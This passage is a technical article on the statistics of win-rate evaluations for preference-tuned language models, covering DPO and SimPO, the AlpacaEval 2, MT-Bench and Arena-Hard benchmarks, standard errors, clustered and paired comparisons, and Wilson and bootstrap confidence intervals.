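# Statistical noise in win-rate evaluations of preference-tuned language models

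## How preference-tuned models are compared by win rate

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, after people or another model have marked the better answer in each pair. Researchers have proposed many loss functions for this stage since 2023, and they usually argue for a new one by comparing finished models. Each model answers a fixed list of prompts, a second language model judges the answers, and the main reported result is the win rate, the share of prompts won. The lists contain only 80 to 805 prompts, and the reported gains are often a few percentage points, so it matters how much the win rate would change if someone repeated the comparison.

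### Preference tuning and its objectives

Tuning usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the preference pairs and then trains the language model to earn high reward without straying far from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can replace both steps. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

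$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_w = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad h_l = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, and $p_0(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the tuned model stays to the reference. At the first training step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss per pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the reference and the rejected one loses it. Each update gives the most weight to the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

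Variants change the terms inside this expression. IPO replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared distance to a target margin, and KTO uses unpaired answers. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model, scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, and requires a margin between the two answers' scores.

### From one prompt to a table entry

AlpacaEval 2, the most widely used of the prompt sets, compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with fixed answers from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of late 2023. One prompt asks what language people in Argentina speak. Meng and colleagues used this set to test Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, after training it with DPO. The model samples each token of its answer at random from its predicted probabilities, with a temperature setting of 0.9 controlling how varied the draws are. GPT-4 Turbo also serves as the judge.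 It receives both answers in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, times 100. They report 37.9 for this DPO model and 40.5 for its SimPO counterpart, and an appendix gives a spread of 1.4 for each.

The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to the opponent's, with a tie counted as half a win. Some tables count ties differently, which can change the result considerably. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports Arena-Hard win rates both ways, and counting ties as half a win raises one DPO model's win rate from 20.4% to 31.2%.

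If a model wins on 36 of 100 prompts, ties on 8 and loses on 56, its win rate is (36 + 4)/100, or 40%. The standard error is the standard deviation the win rate would show if the evaluation were repeated with fresh random draws. We can estimate it from one run by scoring each win as 1, each tie as 0.5 and each loss as 0. The standard deviation of the 100 scores is 0.47, and dividing by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the win rate, here from 30.8% to 49.2%. The 95% means that, over many repetitions, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true win rate.

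Meng and colleagues label their 1.4 a standard deviation, but it has the size of a standard error. A standard error of 1.4 over AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts would mean that single verdicts have a standard deviation of about 40 points, since 40 divided by the square root of 805 is 1.4. If 1.4 is the standard error, the 95% interval around the DPO model's 37.9 is about 35.2 to 40.6.

### The three prompt sets

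| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 two-turn questions | 805 single-turn instructions | 500 single-turn prompts |
| Opponent | none | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 |
| Usual judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict | score from 1 to 10 | probability of a win | five-point preference |
| Verdicts per model | 160 | 805 | 1,000 |
| Published figure | mean score | raw and length-controlled win rate | win rate |

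MT-Bench is the oldest of the three. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote ten questions by hand for each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge grades each model's answers on their own, so MT-Bench does not strictly produce a win rate. Models are compared by the difference between their mean scores.

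AlpacaEval 2 compares every model with the same opponent, on instructions meant to resemble what users typed into an early public chatbot demo. It also reports a length-controlled win rate, because the judge favours long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from which model wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction is, and how much longer the answer is than the opponent's. The effect of length levels off as the difference grows. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over the instructions gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. This estimate is 40.3% for the DPO model above and 44.7% for the SimPO model.

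Arena-Hard draws on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 prompts from the site and sorted them into about 4,000 topics. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and required domain knowledge, and discarded low-rated prompts and topics. They then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and sampled two prompts from each. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with the positions swapped, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. A statistical model for paired contests turns these verdicts into a win rate. The bootstrap gives an interval by resampling the verdicts with replacement many times and recording how much the win rate varies. For the DPO model above, Meng and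 colleagues report a win rate of 32.6%, with a 95% interval from 30.3% to 34.8%.

Preference-optimisation papers from 2026 still use all three sets. Pang and colleagues use AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, as do *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), *AdaDPO* (2026) and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026). *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), *ξ-DPO* (2026) and the main evaluation of *LSC-DPO* (2026) use AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but not Arena-Hard. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses only AlpacaEval 2 for its main results. In this small sample of nine papers, AlpacaEval 2 appears in all nine, MT-Bench in seven and Arena-Hard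 in five.

The judges have changed, although the prompts have stayed the same. Pang and colleagues use GPT-4.1 throughout to save money, and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. *LSC-DPO* leaves Arena-Hard out of its main evaluation because the earlier results it would have to match came from a GPT-4 Turbo judge.

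### Random error and judge bias

A win rate depends on four random draws. The first is the choice of prompts, since another random pick of 250 topics would have given Arena-Hard a different 500 questions. The second is the model's answers, since sampling the same prompt again yields different text. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, largely removes this draw, and Meng and colleagues use it for Arena-Hard but not for AlpacaEval 2. The third is the judge's verdicts, since the judge is also a language model and can return different verdicts on identical input. The fourth is the training seed, which fixes, among other things, the order in which training runs through the preference pairs, so a new seed produces a different model. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, also lists hardware nondeterminism, which acts through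 the draws already named.

Repetition reduces the variance from all four sources. Averaging over $k$ independent draws of one kind divides the variance from that source by $k$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that researchers plan evaluations around this sort of calculation and report how precise their scores are.

More prompts and repeated runs reduce sampling noise, but they don't remove judge bias, such as a preference for long answers, so a precise win rate can still be misleading. Dubois and colleagues instructed the same GPT-4 Turbo model to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% with the concise instruction to 64.3% with the detailed one. Length control, which uses regression to adjust for answer length, narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, removing much of the bias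 but not all of it.

Position bias can be mistaken for random error. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders and got the same verdict in only 65% of cases; in another 30%, the judge favoured whichever answer came first. If one model's answer always comes first, repetition does not remove this bias. Random ordering, as in AlpacaEval, turns it into noise that averages out over many prompts. Judging both orders, as in Arena-Hard, largely cancels a constant preference for the first answer within each prompt.

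Changing the judge can shift every score at once. The DPO model in the running example scores 8.0 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge and 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo. Differences in set-up can have a larger effect. *LSC-DPO* and Pang and colleagues both evaluated Llama-3-8B checkpoints released by the SimPO team, using the same version of Arena-Hard and GPT-4.1 as judge. In *LSC-DPO*, every preference-tuned checkpoint scores below the SFT baseline, but Pang and colleagues rank the SFT model last, at 3.9% against 20.4% for DPO. That reversal is too large to be chance on 500 prompts. The two pipelines probably differ, perhaps in the prompt template or decoding, and rerunning either one would most likely reproduce its own ranking.

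### What the score is meant to estimate

Whether a given draw counts as noise depends on the quantity one wants to know. Dubois and colleagues define the win rate as an expectation over instructions drawn from a distribution $p(x)$:

$$\text{winrate}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the model and the baseline, and $f$ is the judge's predicted preference. On this definition the 805 instructions are a sample, and the score is an estimate of performance on instructions like them. In practice the expectation becomes an average over those same 805 instructions every time. Someone who cares only about this fixed list, say for a place on a leaderboard, can treat the prompts as given. Most claims in papers are broader, because they concern a model's ability to follow instructions in general.

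A second choice is whether to evaluate a checkpoint or a method. A checkpoint is the set of weights produced by one training run. A company about to deploy a checkpoint needs to know how good that particular model is, including the effect of its training seed. A paper that proposes a new objective makes a claim about the results other people will get when they train with it using their own seeds, so the effect of any one seed is noise when evaluating that claim.

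| Quantity of interest | Prompts | Answers | Verdicts | Training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint on these prompts | fixed | noise | noise | fixed |
| This checkpoint on prompts like these | noise | noise | noise | fixed |
| This method on these prompts | fixed | noise | noise | noise |
| This method on prompts like these | noise | noise | noise | noise |

The standard error from the worked example fits the second row. Each prompt's value already includes one random answer and one random verdict, so the spread across prompts reflects all three sources of noise. The standard error is too large for the first row, where the prompts are fixed. It is too small for the last row, because every value came from a single checkpoint and the spread doesn't include variation between seeds.

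Readers cannot always tell which row a published error bar belongs to. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) lists four training seeds and reports a win rate of 95.7 ± 0.4 for its DPO model on 805 instructions, against text-davinci-003, a much older and weaker opponent. The same table lists 770 wins, 1 tie and 34 losses. For these counts, the formula above gives a standard error of 0.7, so the printed 0.4 must measure something else, most likely the spread across the four seeds. If so, it shows how much the method's win rate varies between training runs, but only on a fixed list of prompts.

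More often, a single checkpoint represents the whole method. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* reports twelve figures for DPO, covering four combinations of model and training set-up. All twelve match the 2024 table by Meng and colleagues to the decimal, so the newer paper appears to have reused them. If so, its DPO results depend on the seeds, sampled answers and verdicts from 2024, and repeating the evaluation of the new objective would not reduce the error in the DPO figures.

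## The error from testing on few prompts

Every published win rate depends on which prompts the evaluation used. If AlpacaEval 2 had used a different 805 instructions of the same kind, each model would have scored somewhat higher or lower. The size of this variation depends mainly on the number of prompts, and a single evaluation run is enough to estimate it.

### The standard error of a win rate

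Take a model that beats its opponent on a share $p$ of all prompts of some kind, and suppose for now that ties never occur. On a randomly chosen prompt the verdict $X$ equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$. Its mean is $p$, and its variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The win rate is the mean of $N$ such verdicts. If they are independent their variances add, so the sum has variance $Np(1-p)$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

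$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The true $p$ is unknown, so the formula uses the observed win rate instead. The table shows the formula's results for prompt sets the size of MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with one verdict per prompt.

| Prompts | Win rate | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 5.6 points | 11.0 points | 39.0% to 61.0% |
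| 500 | 50% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 45.6% to 54.4% |
| 805 | 50% | 1.8 | 3.5 | 46.5% to 53.5% |
| 80 | 20% | 4.5 | 8.8 | 11.2% to 28.8% |
| 500 | 20% | 1.8 | 3.5 | 16.5% to 23.5% |
| 805 | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 17.2% to 22.8% |

The error is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. The error is largest at a win rate of 50% and shrinks as the win rate approaches 0% or 100%.

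Ties make the scores less spread out. If a share $t$ of the verdicts are ties, each counted as half a win, the variance falls from $p(1-p)$ to $p(1-p) - t/4$. The AlpacaEval 2 judge also reduces the spread by returning probabilities, since a verdict of 0.6 is closer to the average than a 0 or a 1. For the DPO model that scored 37.9 there, the win-or-loss formula, which uses $p(1-p)$, gives a standard error of 1.7, while Meng and colleagues reported 1.4. Miller points out the same mismatch in Meta's Llama 3 report, which applied the win-or-loss formula to fractional scores and so made some of its intervals too wide. Dividing the standard deviation of the per-prompt scores by $\sqrt{N}$ avoids the problem.

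### MT-Bench and its two-turn questions

MT-Bench reports a mean score, so its error depends on how widely single scores vary. Zheng and colleagues' table comparing models lists means without standard deviations, so the calculation here assumes that single scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Scores between 1 and 10 with mean $\mu$ cannot have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{(10-\mu)(\mu-1)}$. For a model that averages 8.0, this limit is 3.7, and it is reached only if the judge gives nothing but ones and tens.

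With 160 independent scores, a standard deviation of 2 would give a standard error of $2/\sqrt{160}$, or 0.16. But the scores come in pairs, because each of the 80 questions has a follow-up that builds on the first answer. One maths question defines a cubic function and asks for its value at 2, and the follow-up asks where the function equals zero. A model that misreads the function will probably lose points on both turns. The two scores are therefore positively correlated, so the second adds less information than a score on a new question would.

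If the two scores on a question have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is $1+\rho$ times what it would be for 160 independent scores. At $\rho = 1$, the follow-ups add no information and the test effectively has 80 observations. The next table gives the half-width of the 95% interval for several assumed values.

| Standard deviation of one score | $\rho = 0$ (160 independent scores) | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ (80 independent scores) |
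|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Under the middle assumptions, a score of 8.0 has an interval from about 7.6 to 8.4. Many differences between MT-Bench scores are much smaller than that. Zheng and colleagues trained three versions of Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on 4.8, 184 and 370 million tokens of conversation. The versions scored 5.95, 6.04 and 6.00, which is no evidence of a real difference between them.

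Miller gives a standard error that takes the correlation from the data, so that nobody has to assume a value for $\rho$. Call each group of related scores a cluster, write $d_{i,c}$ for the difference between score $i$ in cluster $c$ and the overall mean, and let $n$ be the number of scores:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{j > i} d_{i,c}\, d_{j,c}}$$

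The added term takes each pair of scores in the same cluster once, multiplies their differences from the mean, and sums the products. If the overall mean is 8, a question with scores of 9 and 9 contributes 1, and a question with scores of 9 and 7 contributes -1. If related scores tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. Every cluster in MT-Bench has two scores, so averaging the two turns of each question and applying the ordinary formula to the 80 averages gives almost exactly the same answer.

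Clusters of two can multiply the standard error by at most the square root of 2, a 41% increase. Larger clusters can raise it more. Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 and the clustered one was 1.34, three times as large. On MGSM, which translates each maths question into ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

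Arena-Hard has clusters too, since it contains two prompts from each of 250 topics. They raise the standard error more when a model's results within a topic are more strongly correlated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured such correlations on two other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.74 for maths problems that differ only in the names and numbers filled into a template, and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software repository. Two prompts on one Arena-Hard topic come from real users with different requests, so they probably resemble the programming tasks more. The topic structure would raise the standard error by 2% at a correlation of 0.04 and by 32% at 0.74.

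Fixed categories have the opposite effect. MT-Bench contains ten questions from each of eight categories, and a fresh set built to the same plan would too. The ordinary standard error treats the mix of categories as if it varied from set to set, so it is somewhat too large. Qiu checked this with 500 competition maths problems sorted by subject and difficulty. When every random draw had the same mix, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. When each draw took all its problems from 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, the intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time.

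### Scores near the top of the scale

In the original MT-Bench evaluation, GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 and GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94. Models this strong get full or nearly full marks on many questions, so a better model can't score much higher on them. Any difference between two such models has to come from the remaining questions.

Suppose that answer quality varies around an average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the judge scores each answer at its true quality, up to a limit of 10. If a model's average quality is 10, half its answers hit the limit and its mean score is 9.2. Raising the quality of every answer by 0.4 then raises the mean score by slightly less than 0.2, about half the real gain. The limit also reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 2 points to about 1.2, which lowers the standard error by 42%. The ratio of measured gain to standard error is therefore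 around 14% lower than it would be without the limit.

The loss of statistical precision is moderate in this example, and the greater danger is misreading the gap between scores. Two models at 9.2 and 9.3 may differ more in quality than two models at 6.2 and 6.3. Zheng and colleagues warn that a judge scoring answers one at a time may also miss subtle differences between two particular models, and they found that this method produced more ties than direct comparison.

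### When the usual interval is too narrow

An interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the mean of many independent draws has a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. With few draws, the approximation can be poor. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often these intervals contain the true value.

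In their simplest simulation, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets of pass-or-fail results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They built intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate. Nominal 95% CLT intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

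Some of this shortfall comes from datasets in which the model passes or fails every question. The estimated variance is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. If all true pass rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so are all numbers of passes from 0 to $N$, and these datasets make up $2/(N+1)$ of the total. That is 50% at $N = 3$, 18% at $N = 10$ and 2% at $N = 100$.

In comparisons of preference-tuned models, one model rarely wins on every prompt. By exact binomial calculation, a 95% CLT interval from 80 prompts contains the true win rate 94.3% of the time when that rate is 50%, 93.2% when it is 20%, and 90.7% when it is 5%. This shortfall in coverage therefore matters most for lopsided comparisons, such as a recent model against a much older one, and for small subsets. Each MT-Bench category, for example, has only ten questions. If scores have a standard deviation of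 2 points per question, the 95% interval for one category is about ±1.4 points, using the larger multiplier suited to ten observations instead of 1.96.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for results that are either wins or losses. The Wilson interval contains every value of $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed win rate $\hat{p}$, where the standard error comes from the candidate value $p$ instead of from $\hat{p}$. Solving for the two end points, with $z = 1.96$, gives

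$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2N}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}} \;\pm\; \frac{\dfrac{z}{2N}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{4N\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}$$

Their other method is Bayesian and starts from a uniform prior, which treats all win rates as equally plausible before the test. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+w$ and $1+l$, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

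Suppose a model wins on 16 of 80 prompts, a win rate of 20%. The CLT interval is $20 \pm 8.8$, or 11.2% to 28.8%. The Wilson interval has a centre of $(0.2 + 0.024)/1.048$, or 21.4%, and a half-width of 8.7 points, so it runs from 12.7% to 30.0%. The Bayesian interval, from a Beta distribution with parameters 17 and 65, is 12.7% to 30.1%. All three are about equally wide, but the Wilson and Bayesian intervals are more than a point higher. With few prompts, an observed 20% is more compatible with a true rate of 30% than with one of 11%.

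The methods differ far more when the win rate is near 0% or 100%. If the model wins on all 80 prompts, the CLT interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 95.4% to 100%. On large prompt sets, the choice of method hardly matters for ordinary win rates. At 805 prompts and a win rate of 20%, the Wilson interval is 17.4% to 22.9% and the CLT interval is 17.2% to 22.8%.

Miller recommends the CLT for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute this for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they decline to say how many are enough. They argue for switching anyway because the alternatives take almost no extra effort. That argument is convincing for plain wins and losses, but the Wilson formula and the Beta distribution do not directly fit ties, AlpacaEval 2's probabilities or MT-Bench's scores.

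### The bootstrap and its limits

Arena-Hard computes its confidence intervals with the bootstrap, a method that can resample prompts as well as verdicts. Each round draws $N$ prompts with replacement from the original $N$, so some appear more than once and others drop out, and then recomputes the score. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval.

For a plain average, this procedure gives the ordinary standard error apart from simulation noise, and Miller considers it unnecessary there. It is more useful when the score requires a longer calculation. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate depends on a fitted regression, and Arena-Hard's win rate depends on a statistical model of paired comparisons. Neither has a formula as simple as the one above, but a computer can refit the regression or the model on every resampled list.

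The number of resampling rounds affects the accuracy of the interval's end points. Li and colleagues used 100 rounds when they compared benchmarks, so only two or three recomputed scores fall below the lower end of the interval, and each end point has a simulation error of about a quarter of a standard error. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 rounds, which makes that error negligible.

More rounds of resampling cannot add information that the original prompts lack. If a model wins on all 80 prompts, it also wins on every resampled list, and the interval again has zero width. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues on small datasets, bootstrap intervals, like CLT intervals, contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

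The resampling must also keep clusters together, such as Arena-Hard's two verdicts on each pair of answers. Li and colleagues resample these verdicts, and if they are drawn one at a time, two verdicts on the same answers are treated as independent. The published interval for the DPO model from the running example is 32.6% ± 2.3 points. At that win rate, the win-or-loss formula gives ±4.1 points for 500 prompts, and would give ±2.9 even for 1,000 independent verdicts. Ties probably explain part of the remaining gap. Arena-Hard also gives large losses extra weight, which would narrow the interval further if the software does this by counting a verdict several times. Drawing whole prompts with both their verdicts would give a more trustworthy interval, and drawing whole topics would also account for similarity within a topic.

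Drawing whole clusters works only if there are enough of them. Qiu tested this on sets of 100 maths problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation across repeated draws was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Ordinary intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Drawing whole templates raised the coverage for ten templates to 85%, still well short of 95%. On programming tasks, the same method gave 53% coverage with two repositories and zero with one, because there was no other repository to draw. MT-Bench with 80 questions and Arena-Hard with 250 topics have enough clusters to avoid this particular failure.

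### Separating models with 80 prompts and with 500

Li and colleagues compared how well the benchmarks separate models. They computed a 95% interval on each benchmark for each of 20 leading models of April 2024. Their first measure, separability, is the share of the 190 model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. Their second measure, agreement with confidence, compares a benchmark with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. A pair counts as 1 if both sources separate the two models and rank them in the same order, as −1 if both separate them but rank them in opposite order, and as 0 if either source does not separate them.

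| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |

MT-Bench separated 43 of the 190 pairs of models, and Arena-Hard separated 166. The rank correlations are almost equal because they compare only the order of the models and ignore how uncertain that order is. Judged by rank correlation alone, MT-Bench would look nearly as good as the other two.

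The agreement figures seem inconsistent with their definition. A pair that a benchmark cannot separate counts as 0, so average agreement over all pairs cannot exceed separability, yet the reported figures for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench do. Li and colleagues probably averaged over a smaller group, perhaps the pairs that the human votes separate. In their running text, they also give MT-Bench's agreement as 22.6%, apparently copying its separability by mistake. With either figure, MT-Bench's agreement is far below Arena-Hard's.

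The number of prompts explains part of the gap. Going from 80 prompts to 500 makes intervals 2.5 times narrower if nothing else changes. MT-Bench also separates models less well because its scores are close to the maximum and it grades answers one at a time. The choice of prompts matters too. Li and colleagues used Arena-Hard's selection method to pick 250 prompts from another collection of user conversations, then compared them with 250 random prompts from the same collection. The selected prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs, and the random ones separated 75.6%. Agreement with human rankings differed much more, at 88.6% for the selected prompts and 36.4% for the random ones, so the random set often separated models confidently without matching the human order.

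Arena-Hard's 87.4% separability does not apply to papers on preference objectives. The 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-70B, and most pairs differed widely in ability. Two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data with different losses, are usually much closer in ability. If the way the software resamples verdicts makes Arena-Hard's intervals too narrow, the 87.4% is also somewhat inflated.

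Requiring that two intervals not overlap is also stricter than testing the difference directly. Two 95% intervals with equal standard errors stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 3.9 standard errors, while a direct test of two independent scores needs a difference of 2.8. A direct test may therefore detect a difference between some of the models whose MT-Bench intervals overlap, especially if it compares the two models' results on each shared question.

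### Can a hand-picked list have a sampling error?

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's questions rather than drawing them at random from a larger collection, so a critic can object that a standard error derived from random sampling is meaningless for this benchmark.

Miller treats the questions in any evaluation as draws from a hypothetical, infinite population of questions. The score then estimates the model's underlying skill rather than just its performance on those questions. For MT-Bench, that population is roughly the set of questions the same people might have written following the same plan. The standard error describes how much the score would change if they wrote another 80.

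A critic who rejects this assumption can treat the 80 questions as fixed, as a leaderboard does, but then has no basis for a claim about other questions. Rejecting the assumption is therefore a weak defence of making a general claim without error bars.

The assumption is partly true for Arena-Hard, because Li and colleagues chose its 250 topics at random from somewhat more than 500 that had passed their filter. Someone interested only in the topics that passed the filter could use a smaller standard error, because including about half of them removes about half of the variance that comes from differences between topics. Qiu found this correction necessary for accurate predictions on other benchmarks.

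The objection still partly holds when the prompts are drawn from the wrong population. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the qualities they filtered for may favour technical prompts. Another 5,000 prompts chosen by the same filter would narrow the interval considerably, but it would still estimate the win rate only on prompts that pass the filter, and ordinary users may ask for quite different things.

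## Comparing two models on the same prompts

A paper that proposes a new preference objective claims that its model beats another one, so the difference between the two scores needs an error bar. Two models tend to do badly on the same prompts, and this shared difficulty cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The difference is therefore more precise than the two separate standard errors suggest, by an amount that varies between pairs of models.

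### The variance of a difference

Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the verdicts on two models' answers to prompt $i$, and let $D_i = A_i - B_i$. The average of $D_i$ over the $N$ prompts equals the difference between the two win rates. Its variance follows from expanding the square:

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big((A-\mu_A) - (B-\mu_B)\big)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

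$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{N}}$$

The covariance is positive if the models tend to score above their own averages on the same prompts. Two models tested on separate random prompts would have a covariance of zero, which leaves the unpaired standard error, $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$. Miller also writes the paired version in terms of the two separate standard errors and the correlation $\rho$ between the verdicts:

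$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

If the two models' win rates have equal standard errors, pairing multiplies the standard error of their difference by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The table shows the effect for two models that each win on about 40% of 805 prompts.

| Correlation between verdicts | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
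|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The correlation between two models' scores varies widely in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests that have correct answers. Across the 40 comparisons, pairing reduced the variance of the difference by a median factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation just above 0.5. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the correlation between models adjacent in the ranking ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

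Correlations between judged win rates are probably lower than these, because sampled answers and judge verdicts add noise that the two models do not share. Suppose a model's chance of winning is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The variance of a single verdict is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between prompts and 1/6 from the randomness of one answer and one verdict. Two copies of this model have the same chance of winning on every prompt, but the correlation between their verdicts is only (1/12)/(1/4), or one third.

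AlpacaEval 2 shows its judge the two answers in a random order that the software derives from the instruction (Li, Zhang, Dubois and colleagues, 2023, documentation of *AlpacaEval*). Every tested model's answer to a given prompt therefore appears in the same position. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, this bias helps or harms both models on that prompt. The shared position preserves a correlation between their results that a careless design would lose, and much of the bias cancels in the difference.

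Pairing does not remove the problem of related prompts. If one model's lead comes mostly from a few subjects, the differences $D_i$ are similar within a subject. For one pair of models with a 6.6-point gap on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that grouping the questions by subject multiplied the variance by 31.5, and so the standard error by 5.6. For the median pair, the variance factor was 1.9. The effect can be this large because MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject. Arena-Hard has only two prompts per topic, so the effect must be much smaller there, and averaging the two differences within each topic accounts for it.

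### A worked example on 805 prompts

SimPO and DPO have raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 40.5% and 37.9%, which many different sets of verdicts could produce. The table below shows one such set, invented for illustration, with every verdict simplified to a win or a loss against the reference answer. Model A is the SimPO model and model B is the DPO model.

| | B wins | B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
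| A wins | 220 | 106 | 326 |
| A loses | 85 | 394 | 479 |
| Total | 305 | 500 | 805 |

Model A wins on 21 more prompts than B, a difference of 2.6 points. A single verdict has variance $0.405 \times 0.595 = 0.241$ for A and $0.379 \times 0.621 = 0.235$ for B. The unpaired standard error is therefore $\sqrt{(0.241 + 0.235)/805}$, or 2.4 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 7.4 points.

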